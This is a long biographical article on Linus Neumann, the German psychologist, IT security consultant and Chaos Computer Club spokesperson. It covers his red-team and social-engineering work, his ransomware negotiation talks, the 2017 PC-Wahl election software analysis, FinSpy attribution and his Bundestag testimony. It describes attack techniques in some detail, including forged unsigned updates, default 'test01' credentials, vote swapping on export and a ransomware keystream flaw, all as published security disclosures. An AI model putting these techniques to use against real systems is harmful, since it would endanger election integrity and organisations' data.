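# Linus Neumann: psychologist, IT security consultant and spokesperson of the Chaos Computer Club

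## From a psychology degree to a career in IT security

Linus Neumann is a German IT security consultant and hacker who trained as a psychologist. He is a spokesperson for the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), Europe's largest association of hackers, and hosts Logbuch:Netzpolitik, a weekly podcast on digital politics, with Tim Pritlove. He has testified several times as an expert witness before committees of the Bundestag, the German parliament. Journalists and politicians ask for his judgement partly because he has taken apart technology the state relies on. In *Linus Neumann meets Hajo Schumacher*, London Speaker Bureau credits him and his CCC colleagues with hacking the IT systems of a Bundestag election and analysing government spy software, though the bureau sells his lectures and describes him generously. Neumann also tends to answer dramatic questions soberly. When Klaus Lüber (2026) asked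 him in *Security means to reduce vulnerability* to rate the threat of cyberattacks against Germany, he said the problem was less an all-powerful enemy than the country's own vulnerability and lack of resilience.

In IT security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or procedure that lets someone do what the system should prevent. Flaws in procedure are the ones that interest a psychologist, because a program can work as intended and still lead a tired employee to give away a password.

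### Training as a psychologist

According to London Speaker Bureau's *Chat Club with Linus Neumann*, Neumann has been fascinated by source code since the age of ten. In *Interview with Linus Neumann*, the Horst Görtz Institute for IT Security (HGI) in Bochum asked why he had then studied psychology. He replied that he had thought he knew enough about computers and ought to learn something about people.

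Neumann is a Diplom-Psychologe, according to London Speaker Bureau's *Linus Neumann*. The Diplom was a single degree, usually taking about five years and including a thesis, that German universities awarded before they switched to bachelor's and master's degrees. It is equivalent to a master's and does not by itself entitle the holder to practise psychotherapy. There is no documentation of where or when Neumann earned his. *Psycho*, a page on his own website, lists one scientific article and no university. The psychology institute of the Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin hosts a passage from an early draft of that article, so he may have studied in Berlin, though this is only a reasonable guess.

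In 2010, the *International Journal of Behavioral Development* published *How the internet is changing the implementation of traditional research methods*, in which Denissen, Neumann and van Zalk reviewed two sorts of research that the web had made possible. In one, psychologists put their traditional questionnaires online. They concluded that this usually does not harm how consistently and accurately a questionnaire measures, and that people who answer online are typically no less representative of the population than the participants of older studies. That is a modest standard, since psychologists have long recruited many of their participants among students. The article also covers how to protect participants' anonymity, question minors, and question the same people repeatedly to see how they develop. Repeated questioning makes anonymity harder to protect, because a researcher who follows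 one child over several years has to be able to recognise that child's answers.

The other kind of research, called cyberpsychology, is about online life itself. Here Denissen and colleagues were interested in development, for instance in how adolescents disclose personal information online.

The draft passage on the Humboldt site is bolder. In *Using the Internet as a Conceptional Tool for Scientists*, Denissen, Neumann and Van Zalk imagined an open platform where researchers upload their papers and rate each other's work. Ratings from frequently cited researchers would count for more, an idea taken from Google, which ranks frequently cited websites higher. Literature reviews could be kept in wikis, though they doubted that wikis suited controversial subjects or highly original work. They wrote that publishing houses were becoming obsolete and that peer review might one day become obsolete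 too. They also sketched a more cautious version, in which a set number of reviewers must agree before a paper earns a mark of quality. Hackers have also long demanded free access to knowledge, but three people signed the passage, and it doesn't show who wrote which part.

### Into paid security work

There is also little documentation of how Neumann went from there to earning a living in security. *Human Factors in IT Security* (Neumann, 2017), a chapter in a management book, gives the CCC's Berlin branch as his address and lists no employer. In 2019 he told HGI about his work as a consultant. His 2023 speaker profile, the Chaos Computer Club's *Linus Neumann*, describes him as doing "this IT insecurity thing for a living", again without listing an employer. The earliest dated record of his job at Security Research Labs in Berlin is *Linus Neumann*, a 2024 conference announcement by the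 analyst firm KuppingerCole that gives his title as Head of Security Strategy, though he may have joined years earlier.

Security Research Labs does penetration testing and security consulting, judging by the job titles of two employees whom Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin invited to give a guest lecture on ransomware. The firm also researches ransomware, which is malicious software that encrypts a victim's data so that the attacker can demand money. In *Unlocked! Recovering files taken hostage by ransomware*, a talk at the Chaos Computer Club's 2023 congress, a speaker with the handle muelli presented tools against Black Basta, described in the talk's subtitle as the second most used ransomware in Germany. A copy of the session text on the events site Calendify links to the firm's code page. Black Basta's encryptor combined the files with a stream of key bytes, but did so incorrectly. Where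 the original file contains only zeros, as virtual disk images do over long stretches, the encrypted version reveals the key bytes. Anyone who finds them can often recover large parts of the file without paying.

KuppingerCole lists Neumann's work as red team assessments, strategic security improvements and incident management for medium and large organisations. "Strategic" here means deciding what a client should repair or change first. Incident management begins after an attack has succeeded. It involves finding out how the intruders came in, removing them, getting the business running again, and informing the authorities and the people whose data was lost. KuppingerCole adds that Neumann tries to keep organisations operational while making them safer. These aims conflict because the safest settings often prevent people from working.

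### How a test attack runs

A penetration test is an agreed attack on a client's system to find vulnerabilities before criminals do. The client and testers first agree in writing which systems the testers may attack, when and how. Without permission, the same acts can be a crime in Germany. The testers then find out which machines can be reached from the internet and which programs and versions run on them. After that, they look for flaws with automatic scanners and by hand.

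Many of the flaws are mundane. In *Disclosure Hack and Back* (2023), a talk Neumann gave with two others at the Chaos Computer Club's summer camp, one speaker described a Spanish media company that had left a configuration folder open to the internet. The login details in it gave access to 478 of the company's software projects. A hired tester who finds such a flaw tries it out as far as the contract allows, documents each step, rates the flaw's severity and proposes a fix. Ideally, the client later brings the testers back to check that the fix works.

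A penetration test shows the client which holes a given system has. A red team assessment is broader. Specialists imitate a real attacker against the whole organisation, including its staff, and work towards a goal such as control of the central directory of user accounts. Only a few people on the client's side know about it. The red team chooses its own way in, which may well be a forged email. Once inside, it secures its foothold, collects more passwords, moves from machine to machine and tries to reach the goal before the defenders, the blue team, notice. Afterwards both teams review who did what and when, and which alarms nobody looked at.

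The camp talk gives a good description of the real attackers that red teams imitate. After an attack, a member of a company's blue team sent the CCC a digital key that the intruder had left behind. An acquaintance of the speakers used it to look around the intruder's server. The gang planted a scheduled task on a victim's computer so that its access would survive a restart. A command hidden in the task opened a connection from the victim's network to the gang, which used it to collect login tickets and complete copies of the account directory. The gang stayed off victims' machines as much as possible and worked through relays. Many of its tools were open-source software that professional testers also use, and the speakers compared its server to the home folder of a badly organised penetration tester.

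Neumann could be called a penetration tester, depending on how strictly one takes the title. KuppingerCole, the CCC and the speakers' bureau call him a strategist, a spokesperson, a hacker or a consultant, but never a penetration tester. However, he told HGI that he regularly carries out test attacks and training for customers, and his present job includes red team assessments.

### Hacking Brains

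Neumann's two fields, psychology and IT security, meet in social engineering, the practice of getting into a system by deceiving people. It exploits ordinary human traits. Reiser's Munich lecture notes, *IT-Sicherheit*, list helpfulness, trust, fear, respect for authority, curiosity and laziness, among others. Neumann's 2017 chapter opens with a hacker whose target has a well-configured mail server with no known holes left, and for whom an undisclosed one would cost too much. Neumann wrote that in this case "you just ask for the password."

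He developed the point in 2019 at the SecHuman Summer School of the Ruhr-Universität Bochum. *Linus Neumann has also confirmed* (2019) had announced him for the event. That December he returned to the subject at the CCC's annual congress, in a talk called *Hirne Hacken* (Hacking Brains). In the abstract he complained that the overwhelming majority of successful attacks rely on human factors, while few researchers want to study them. He wrote that the security profession calls users stupid and declares the problem out of scope. He had also written about the subject for psychologists, in the magazine *Report Psychologie*.

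Neumann bases his explanation on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1 thinking, which is fast, automatic and takes little effort, and System 2 thinking, which is slow and analytical. People log in, click away warnings and open attachments with System 1, because they have done so thousands of times. In the Bochum interview, Neumann argued that training people to spot forged emails has little chance of working because it addresses System 2, which is probably not active at all during an attack. Boredom and panic both help the attacker. Neumann admitted that he had nearly fallen for such an attack himself, although he knows the tricks and uses them for a living.

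Neumann therefore argued that the remedy had to lie in the design of the system, an approach he summed up as IT security for users, not against them. His main example was the macro, a small program inside an Office document, which criminals had used for years to smuggle in malicious software. Microsoft's programs did warn users, but they showed a huge button for ignoring the warning and hid the safer choice, and years of pointless warnings had taught people to click them away. Neumann thought it wrong to blame users before anyone had questioned the design of that screen. In 2022 Microsoft began to block macros in files from the internet by default, the kind of change he had been asking for. He also said that if companies stopped handling password changes through emails and web logins, users would form other habits, and a forged email asking for a new password would be less likely to fool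 them.

Research on forced password changes supports Neumann's complaint about rules that work against users. Benenson (2024), in *Menschengerechte IT-Sicherheit*, cites a study of about 8,000 expired accounts at a university that made people change their passwords every three months. People who obeyed the rule gained little by it, because researchers who knew one of a user's old passwords could work out another in five attempts or fewer in 17 per cent of cases, and in under three seconds in 41 per cent.

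Gehri (2020), an employee of the Swiss security company InfoGuard, describes the congress talk in *Psychology*. According to Gehri, Neumann said that up to 50 per cent of simulated phishing campaigns succeed. Phishing is the use of forged messages to obtain passwords or plant malicious software. Gehri does not state who ran the campaigns, how many people received the emails or what counted as success, so the figure is hard to use. Gehri also reports that Neumann recommended awareness training before any simulated attack. This is hard to reconcile with the Bochum interview, and InfoGuard sells such training.

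Research on whether training works partly supports Neumann's opponents. Volkamer, Renaud and colleagues, in *Erklärvideo "Online-Betrug"*, found that people recognised phishing emails significantly better after watching a five-minute video. However, the benefit wears off. Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues, in *Phishing awareness and education*, start from an earlier study in which participants still did better four months after an awareness programme than before it, but no longer did after six. People also recognise a forgery more easily when they are looking for one and thinking deliberately, using System 2, than when they are hurrying through their inbox.

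Training looks less effective in trials that test people while they work. In an eight-month trial of more than 20,000 employees, it made almost no difference, while some lures, such as an urgent notice about the dress code, consistently fooled more people than others. Among more than 4,700 people in Germany, those who had taken classroom courses did worse than average, though this may be because employers send their most careless staff to them. These results are closer to Neumann's view than to that of the training companies. They do not prove his other claim, that better design would solve the problem, but some designs do take the decision away from System 1 altogether. A passkey, for instance, is a login credential that works only on the genuine website, so a user on a forged page has no password to give away.

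### Negotiating with extortionists

Four years later, Neumann returned to the theme with a talk on what happens after a victim clicks, listed in the Chaos Computer Club's timetable for 28 December 2023 as "Hirne hacken: Hackback Edition". The title plays on "hackback", the term used in German debate for a state counterattack on the computers an attack comes from. He spoke with Kai Biermann, an investigative journalist who had uncovered members of the ransomware gang Conti. In its programme, the club said that the two negotiate with extortionists so that the audience doesn't have to, and that haggling over several million can be fun when the money is someone else's. According to the summary in Class Central's *Hirne Hacken*, Neumann spoke as a consultant who had managed incidents and negotiated with various ransomware groups, and the talk covered the game theory of such negotiations, how the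 gangs are organised internally, and which protective measures really help.

The gangs are professional in some ways. DW's *Help, we've been hacked!* (2026) describes groups with developers, negotiators, "customer support" and clear deadlines. But they are also as careless as their victims. On the server described in the camp talk, the key that the gang had left at the victim's company opened an ordinary account and, by mistake, the administrator's account too. The speakers and their helpers used what they found there to warn about 30 organisations, many of which did not answer at first. One that did sent them another key and the address of a second server, and what they found there brought the total to about 50.

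The Chaos Computer Club's speakers explained at the camp that gangs now make their money either by encrypting a victim's network and selling the key, or by copying the data and threatening to publish it. Of three organisations that had turned to the speakers, the first had lost 40 gigabytes and the others more. A company with good backups can do without the key, and if it does buy one, it can test it on a few files. But backups don't help against the threat to publish, and the company cannot check whether the gang has deleted its copy.

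## Spokesperson of the Chaos Computer Club and co-host of Logbuch:Netzpolitik

By the time of the camp talk, the Chaos Computer Club had been exposing badly secured computer systems for about forty years. Wau Holland and others founded it in West Berlin on 12 September 1981, in the rooms of the newspaper *Die Tageszeitung*. The club is a registered association based in Hamburg and had about 7,700 members in 2018. Local groups, called Erfa-Kreise, meet in many German cities and in neighbouring countries. The club says its work covers surveillance, privacy, freedom of information and data security, among other subjects, and includes campaigns, events, lobbying, publications and anonymising services.

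The club became famous in 1984 through Bildschirmtext, an online service of the German post office. The club had reported a flaw, but the operator insisted that the system was safe. The hackers then used the service to make a Hamburg bank pay the club 134,000 marks, and returned the money the next day in front of the press. Neumann's best-known work for the club has followed a similar course.

### Speaking for the club

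Neumann is one of several spokespersons who explain the Chaos Computer Club's findings and demands to journalists. He also writes for the club. In July 2016 the club posted a statement under the name "linus" calling for a pardon for Chelsea Manning, the American soldier who had passed secret documents to WikiLeaks. The club's news page for January 2025 has one item under that name and others under colleagues' names.

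It is unclear when Neumann became a spokesperson for the Chaos Computer Club. In *Software to capture votes in upcoming national election is insecure* (2017), a press release on election software dated 7 September, the club introduced him as "a speaker for the CCC", but he may have had the role for years by then. The club's website carries his *Stellungnahme zum Gesetz zur Förderung der elektronischen Verwaltung* (2013), a paper on secure email for public authorities that he alone signed. He wrote a paper on police spy software, *Stellungnahme zur „Quellen-TKÜ“* (2016), with Constanze Kurz, Frank Rieger and Dirk Engling, who have all been spokespersons too.

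### Logbuch:Netzpolitik

Many people know Neumann's voice from the podcast rather than from the club's press work. His co-host, Tim Pritlove, also belongs to the CCC. Pritlove produces podcasts under the Metaebene label, including Freak Show, Raumzeit, UKW and CRE, which grew out of the radio show of the club's Berlin branch. He was also involved in Project Blinkenlights, a 2001 installation that turned the windows of a Berlin office building into a giant screen.

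The first episode came out on 28 October 2011, according to the directory Pod Engine. According to the episode's notes, available in Metacast's *LNP001 State of the Union*, the hosts wanted to cover digital politics in the German-speaking countries in a largely neutral and calm way, explain the background, and above all find the right tone. The Chaos Computer Club's *Logbuch:Netzpolitik* (2019), an entry in the programme of a hacker camp, describes the podcast as usually weekly. It had reached number 564 by 5 November 2026, an average of about one episode every ten days.

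In a normal episode, the two of them discuss the news. In spring 2025 they often began with listeners' feedback and then covered subjects such as the electronic patient record, the new government's coalition agreement, and the cuts to the American cybersecurity agency CISA. The show has kept its calm tone more than its neutrality. Pritlove's *LNP559 Nur die Liebe zählt* (2026), recorded on the 25th anniversary of the attacks of 11 September 2001, opens with Pritlove asking Neumann what he had been doing that day. Neumann replied that he had wanted to play Pong, a reference to the game on the Blinkenlights screen. He added that a complete idiot had been governing the United States at the time, and that nobody could imagine this today. Pritlove pointed out that the two men had not yet met in 2001.

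In the notes to the November episode, Pritlove's *LNP564 Im Himmel regiert der liebe Gott* (2026), the hosts announced that they were celebrating the results of the American midterm elections. But they spent most of their time on the Digital Networks Act, a planned EU telecommunications law that few general news programmes would cover at such length. They also discussed the dangers of a 6G standard that would let mobile networks sense their surroundings, and several Austrian news stories about state trojans, smart glasses and facial recognition by the police.

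Guests join when they know more about a subject than the hosts do. Andre Meister was the first guest to come to the studio, according to *Schlagwort*, a topic page of the news site netzpolitik.org. He had revealed that the Berlin police were collecting the data of every phone logged in to a given radio mast, and he explained his research to the hosts. Neumann also used to write for netzpolitik.org, though the dates are uncertain. Episode 504 was an interview in English with Meredith Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messenger Signal.

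The hosts record some episodes in front of an audience. On 2 July 2022, according to Fusion ConTent's *Logbuch* (2022), they recorded on stage at the Fusion festival with the activists Katharina Nocun and Karl Engelhardt as guests. The recording, Pritlove, Neumann and colleagues' *Logbuch:Netzpolitik 434*, includes interpreters' translations as extra audio tracks. Four years later, at the at.tension festival in Lärz, they spoke to Stefan Pelzer of the Zentrum für Politische Schönheit, a group of political performance artists. Police had repeatedly stopped the group's bus and found that it met every regulation. In the notes to the episode, Pritlove's *LNP558 Negatives Nachtatverhalten* (2026), the hosts accuse the police in Chemnitz of plainly unlawful conduct, a dispute that was about to go to court. The bus's owner told the story on stage, with no police officer there to respond.

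There are no reliable figures for how many people listen to the podcast. Neumann's speaker profile for the Chaos Computer Club's 2023 camp describes its audience as large, but that description is quoted from ChatGPT.

### The election software PC-Wahl

The club published its analysis of PC-Wahl in September 2017, and its press release linked to an episode of the podcast on the subject. PC-Wahl was a program for organising elections and recording, adding up and transmitting their results. Its maker, Vote IT, advertised that every German state except the city states used it. A Bundestag election was due on 24 September, and people had been worrying about foreign hackers for more than a year.

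The analysts were Thorsten Schröder, Linus Neumann and Martin Tschirsich. DW's *Hackers find flaws in vote-counting software* (2017) reports that the CCC independently confirmed their findings. This is misleading, because the report was a CCC publication and Neumann was the club's spokesperson. But the three published their attack tools with the source code so that others could repeat the attacks.

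Germans vote on paper, and poll workers count the votes by hand. The Federal Constitutional Court declared the use of voting computers unconstitutional in 2009. Software is used only after the count, as Schröder, Neumann and Tschirsich explain in *Analyse einer Wahlsoftware*. Polling stations mostly phone their results to the municipality. In Hesse, the state the three looked at most closely, an official typed the figures into PC-Wahl, which uploaded them to a central server for the electoral districts. Municipalities also sent quick reports directly to a state web portal, which normally published them automatically after two minutes.

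Earlier attempts to inspect the program had failed. Ingo Hoeft, a poll worker, had sued for access and lost, partly on the argument that secrecy was essential to the security of the election. Schröder and colleagues rejected this argument by citing the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule that an encryption method must be safe even if the enemy knows exactly how it works, as long as the key stays secret, which it did not in PC-Wahl.

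The most far-reaching attack used PC-Wahl's updates. The program downloaded them in encrypted form from the maker's server, and every copy contained the same key. Because that key could encrypt as well as decrypt, anyone who had a copy of the program could create a forged update that all the other copies would accept. The updates had no digital signatures, which would have prevented this. The maker would have signed each update with a private key that it kept to itself, and customers' programs would have contained only a public key, which can check a signature but not produce one.

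An attacker still had to get the forged update onto the server, which was easy. PC-Wahl's maker shared the server with 5,507 other customers of a hosting company and had left test scripts on it that let people upload files. One of these scripts accepted "test01" as both user name and password. Once the forged update was on the server, PC-Wahl's own update function would have delivered it to the election offices.

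To show what such an update could do, the three made a small change to the program so that it swapped the votes of two parties. In their example, a party with 300 votes received its rival's 400. The swap happened only when PC-Wahl exported the results, so the official at the screen still saw the correct numbers. The change also switched off the program's integrity check.

A second attack, which needed no update, used login details for the central results server that Hesse's municipal IT provider, ekom21, had put on a public website. The details were encrypted, but the program that could decrypt them was also available for download. All the configuration files the three examined, from several elections, contained the same login, which allowed changes to every municipality's results. The server was on an internal network, but many institutions and private companies had access to it, and one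 remote-access account had "test" as both its user name and password. The result files were not signed either, so the recipients could not have noticed a change.

### What an attacker could have falsified

An attacker could have changed the preliminary results that politicians and television stations react to on election night. Changing who sits in parliament would have been much harder, because poll workers know what they counted and officials check the figures before they announce the final result. Schröder and colleagues thought that a manipulation would very probably be discovered, but that it might badly damage trust in democracy. DW reported that the final result could not be changed at all, but the Chaos Computer Club warned in its press release that discovery depended on the procedures in each state.

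Neumann gave DW a dramatic example in which hackers give the right-wing party AfD 20 per cent, its supporters celebrate, and two days later the poll workers say that these are not the numbers they counted. Officials would then have to declare the result invalid and hold another election, he said, and there would probably be people with pitchforks in the streets. His claim about a new election is weak, because the paper ballots would still exist and officials could correct the figures from them. The loss of trust is more plausible, since a losing party's supporters would call a corrected result a fraud.

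The study also had limits that the headlines left out. *German hackers say vote software a security 'write-off'* (2017) quotes Neumann as saying that PC-Wahl "should never have been used". But he and his colleagues had not tested whether it added up votes correctly or examined how the other 15 states transmitted their results. They suspected, without having tested it, that the same company's Votemanager was no better, partly because its maker had bought PC-Wahl for 2.6 million euros, apparently without examining it thoroughly. They had better reason to think that the problem of unsigned result files extended to competing products, because the state authorities prescribed the format and those products had to use it too.

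### How the maker and the authorities replied

The three had contacted Vote IT in June. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's civilian cybersecurity agency, which answers to the interior ministry, also helped the company from 28 July. But Vote IT publicly told *Der Spiegel* that the software had no security-relevant weaknesses. Neumann called this "a very questionable statement", since his team had already watched the company try to fix them.

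The repairs to the servers fixed the flaws the three had reported, but the repairs to the program did not work. On 31 August Vote IT added checksums, short numbers calculated from a file that change when the file changes. But anyone can calculate a checksum, and these came in the same package as the update, so a forger could replace them. On 5 September the company signed the main program, but PC-Wahl still did not check the signature before installing an update, so a forged, unsigned version could replace the signed one. On 13 September, after the club had gone public, Vote IT asked users to check the signature of each update by hand, but its instructions left out the essential step of comparing the signer's cryptographic fingerprint. Schröder and colleagues broke this version in less than 24 hours while following the instructions exactly.

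Vote IT also offered an option to sign the results themselves, but the program wrote the signing key's password to the hard disk unencrypted.

The authorities did better with a procedural change. Hesse's election officer ordered the municipalities to verify every transmission through an independent channel. Schröder and colleagues considered this distrust of the program appropriate, but asked what the point of using it was in that case. A fast provisional figure is still useful, however, if somebody checks it afterwards. The federal election administrator, Dieter Sarreither, told DW that a Russian attack remained "very unlikely". The security expert Mark Galeotti agreed, arguing that Russia had the ability but little to gain. Neither of them disputed the flaws. Neumann was talking about how little effort an attack would take, since he and his friends had needed only a couple of evenings at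 home.

On 18 September, six days before the election, the CCC donated open-source code that signs updates and result files and checks the signatures automatically, and published it with instructions for building it into PC-Wahl. The three would have preferred a system of certificates for all election offices, with the signing keys on smart cards, but thought that the makers and the election officers had neither the will nor the time left to set one up. The club also demanded public source code for election software, public reports of security audits, and a recount by hand whenever the electronic and manual results differ. In its press release, it still told readers to vote.

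### The state trojan FinSpy

A state trojan is spy software that police or intelligence services secretly install on a suspect's device. The CCC analysed a German one in 2011. Eight years later, Schröder and Neumann examined FinSpy, a commercial product that the Munich company FinFisher sold to governments, at the request of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, which goes to court over civil rights. The organisation had filed a criminal complaint because somebody had used the software against the Turkish opposition in 2017, luring people to a copy of a website the movement used to organise.

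From 18 July 2015, German companies needed a licence to export such software outside the EU, so the case depended on whether the Turkish version was older than that. In *Evolution einer privatwirtschaftlichen Schadsoftware für staatliche Akteure* (2019), Schröder and Neumann dated it mainly by the ready-made components it contained, since a program cannot have been finished before its newest component was written. Traces in the Turkish version showed that its makers could not have finished it before 2016. Schröder and Neumann treated the dates stored in the program's files as weaker evidence, because these can be forged.

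To show who had made the malware, Schröder and Neumann then compared 28 pieces of Android malware from 2012 to 2019. All of them hid the settings for the individual target in the same unusual place and in a similar format. Some came from a 2014 leak of FinFisher's own material, which tied the rest to the company. Schröder and Neumann considered whether somebody else had copied the code, but thought this implausible because a copier would also have had to rebuild the unknown systems that the spyware works with, and would have had little reason to keep developing it for years.

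The two published their report on 28 December 2019, presented it at the club's congress and later explained it in person to customs investigators and the Munich public prosecutor. In October 2020 the authorities searched more than 15 homes and offices. By March 2022 FinFisher was insolvent, after prosecutors had moved to freeze its assets (Chaos Computer Club, *Stage win*, 2022). It is hard to judge how much the two analysts contributed to this. The complaint came before their report, which confirmed and extended similar findings already published by Access Now. The club credited an international community of researchers. Schröder expected FinFisher's staff and customers to move to its competitors, and Neumann hoped those companies would face legal and financial consequences too. The criminal proceedings were still going on at the time.

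### Reporting flaws to companies

Most of the flaws that hackers report are less spectacular, and the usual difficulty is getting somebody to listen. The 2023 camp talk also covered this problem. According to the Chaos Computer Club's programme, the speakers had reported vulnerabilities to various companies in the months before, besides warning the ransomware gang's victims. They announced the talk as a two-part guide to failure, with one part for companies that want to know how to mishandle a vulnerability report they got for free, and the other for people who hack for ransomware groups.

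A company that receives such a report can't always tell from an unexpected email whether the sender is helping or threatening it. If the sender publishes at once, criminals can use the flaw before the company fixes it, but if he waits forever, the company may never fix it. Hackers therefore usually report privately first and publish later. Vote IT had almost three months between the first contact and publication, and released its first attempt to secure the updates with a week left.

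Neumann criticizes companies that blame the attacker. In January 2025, the Chaos Computer Club published a statement on its website under the name "linus" about D-Trust, a digital certificate provider that had suffered a large data leak. The statement accused the company of using portentous cyber rhetoric to distract from its own responsibility.

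## Expert witness in the Bundestag on the IT security acts of 2015 and 2021

Neumann has also taken the club's complaints to the Bundestag. In 2015 and 2021, he told its members that bills meant to improve IT security would do little to improve it.

### How a committee hearing works

Bundestag committees examine bills and can invite outside experts to a public hearing. A committee must hold a hearing on a bill if a quarter of its members demand it. The parliamentary groups nominate the experts, so the opposition chooses some of them. Experts normally submit a written statement and then answer questions in person. Their advice is not binding, and the governing parties can use their majority to pass a bill despite the experts' objections.

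The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 124. Sitzung* (2021) records that on 1 March 2021 the interior committee gave six experts five minutes each for opening statements. Each parliamentary group could then ask one expert two questions or two experts one question each, and there was time for a second round. Parliament broadcast the session and later published the transcript with the written statements. Members often question the experts their own group nominated. It is not documented who nominated Neumann, but Tabea Rößner of the Greens put both her opening questions to him.

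Four of the experts took part by video link, which failed at first. Neumann cited the failure as an example of the state of digitalisation in Germany. The chair, Andrea Lindholz, protested for the record that it had never happened before. The link failed again two hours later, while another expert was speaking.

Neumann's earlier appearances are less well documented. *Effektive IT-Sicherheit fördern* (Neumann, 2014), addressed to the committee on the digital agenda for its session of 7 May 2014, covers the quality of open-source software, end-to-end encryption (which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message) and the oversight of security policy. The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 44. Sitzung* (2015) and *Wortprotokoll der 44. Sitzung* (2015) both list him as an expert at the interior committee's hearing of 20 April 2015 on the first IT Security Act. In 2021 he recalled testifying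 years earlier on the E-Government Act and the E-Justice Act, but gave no dates.

Those older hearings dealt with De-Mail, a state-certified email service that was supposed to be secure. The Chaos Computer Club (2013) had warned that the servers of its few providers would become extremely attractive targets. In 2021 Neumann told the committee that the head of Deutsche Telekom, one of those providers, now called De-Mail a dead horse.

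The club also advised the legal affairs committee on state trojans in 2017 and the interior committee on encryption in 2020. *Sicherheit gestalten statt Unsicherheit verwalten* (Neumann, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) mentions both occasions without naming the speaker.

### The first IT Security Act

The 2015 bill was mainly about critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water and telecommunications. Operators would have to meet security standards, prove compliance every two years, and report serious incidents to the BSI. Neumann (2015) made five criticisms of the bill in *Stellungnahme zum Gesetz zur Erhöhung der Sicherheit informationstechnischer Systeme (IT-Sicherheitsgesetz)*, dated 17 April.

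He complained above all that the bill did nothing for ordinary users. The BSI had reported two thefts of login details in 2014, affecting 16 million and 18 million internet users. The data had probably come from online services that had protected their customers badly, and those services faced no consequences. Michael Hange, then president of the BSI, was also worried about these thefts and began his own statement with them (Hange 2015, *Stellungnahme für die Anhörung des Innenausschusses zum Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung*). But the bill was aimed at outages of critical infrastructure, and Neumann found no attack in the BSI's reports that had caused one. Later attacks weakened this argument. In December 2015 hackers cut off the electricity of more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine, and two months later ransomware crippled a hospital in Neuss.

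Second, Neumann criticized the bill's bureaucracy. Security departments, he wrote, already spent most of their time on checklists and certificates, while attackers looked for real weaknesses. Third, he objected that the bill let each industry propose its own security standards. Companies would save money by agreeing on what they all did already, so the weakest common level would become the official standard.

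The fourth criticism concerned data protection. The bill allowed telecommunications companies to store connection data to deal with faults. Neumann pointed out that some companies kept such data for 3 days and others for 180, so it could hardly be essential for repairs, and that stored data could be stolen. Finally, he argued that companies did not trust the BSI because it answered to the interior ministry, which wanted to use vulnerabilities for surveillance. The reporting duties would give the BSI even more knowledge of vulnerabilities.

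He concluded that none of the steps in the bill would meaningfully improve security, and that the new reporting and documentation duties would use up resources companies needed to protect themselves. He wanted the state to pay for checks of widely used open-source software instead. Companies have little reason to pay for checking code that their competitors also use for free, which helps explain why Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for two years. For commercial software, he wanted manufacturers to be liable for negligence.

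Neumann wrote in 2015 that information and training seemed to be the only promising way to make people less vulnerable to deception, and that no technical system could compensate for this weakness. Four years later, he was arguing almost the opposite in his work on social engineering.

The Bundestag passed the act that June. Its effect is hard to judge. In 2021 Neumann and his co-authors wrote that the club's fears had come true, citing five years of growing ransomware attacks. But ransomware grew worldwide, so its growth is weak evidence about the effect of a German law. Martin Schallbruch, another expert at the 2021 hearing, said the act had clearly improved security in critical infrastructure. He was not neutral, because he had run the interior ministry's IT department when it drafted the act.

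An independent evaluation might have settled the matter. The 2015 act required one for its rules on critical infrastructure, but the government never carried it out. According to Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left Party, the government argued that there was no point in evaluating a law it was about to replace. Manuel Atug of AG KRITIS, a group of specialists in critical infrastructure, replied that the main rules for operators were hardly changing. As an example of what an evaluation could have examined, he said that fewer than 50 of Germany's roughly 5,000 waterworks were large enough to count as critical.

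### Secure for everyone or for no one

The interior ministry worked on the second act for more than two years, and most outsiders knew the drafts only from leaks. In December 2020 the ministry gave associations little more than a day to comment on a revised version. Neumann wrote his statement on the resulting bill with Frank Rieger, Dirk Engling and Matthias Marx. The statement's title means "shaping security instead of administering insecurity".

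Neumann and colleagues mainly argued that a system can only be secure for all its users or insecure for all of them. To read a suspect's messages with a state trojan, the police need a vulnerability in the phone's operating system, and the same vulnerability is in the phones of doctors, ministers and the police themselves. If the police report it, the manufacturer fixes it and they lose access. If they keep it secret, criminals or foreign intelligence services may find it too. Neumann and colleagues concluded that the state could not keep vulnerabilities for its agencies and also promise its citizens secure technology.

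They had evidence that the authorities kept such secrets. The Federal Criminal Police Office had refused to release information about its surveillance software, partly because manufacturers might then fix the vulnerabilities it exploited. Since 2017 the interior ministry had also run an agency, ZITiS, whose tasks included breaking encryption. In the hearing, Neumann compared the BSI to someone sweeping up behind a ministry that ran around starting fires. Christoph Bernstiel of the governing CDU/CSU rejected this and called the ministry one of the main guarantors of IT security.

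Neumann also told the committee that the greatest damage from cyberattacks had come from vulnerabilities that states had kept secret. He was thinking of WannaCry and NotPetya, two attacks of 2017 that spread through a Windows flaw the American intelligence agency NSA had known about for years. The example is strong but does not fully support his point, because Microsoft had released a fix about two months before WannaCry and the victims had not installed it. An earlier warning would have given them more time, but many would probably not have used it.

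Taken literally, "secure for everyone or for no one" is an exaggeration. A flaw that takes a million euros or physical access to exploit endangers a minister but hardly a pensioner. But an agency that keeps a flaw secret can't control who else discovers it, and the people at risk never get to weigh that danger against the benefit to the police. Atug suggested that agencies report every flaw they find and use only those that are already public, since many targets take months or years to install a fix. The police would still have many flaws to use, although fewer that work against careful criminals.

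### Port scans and orders to clean up computers

A port scan is an automatic check of which services on a computer answer requests from the internet. Under § 7b of the bill, the BSI could scan federal bodies, critical infrastructure and certain large companies for known weaknesses. The agency would get ten new posts for this, costing about 1.2 million euros a year plus 1.7 million at the start.

Neumann told the committee that he was fairly content for the BSI to be allowed to scan the internet, as he had been doing for decades. But he objected that private companies already did this and sold the results cheaply or gave them away. He added that attackers were faster, because their programs exploit a weakness as soon as they find it. Their speed is not a strong objection, since a warning still helps everyone they have not reached yet. Sven Herpig of the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung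 wanted the BSI to scan private connections too, so that internet providers could warn their customers.

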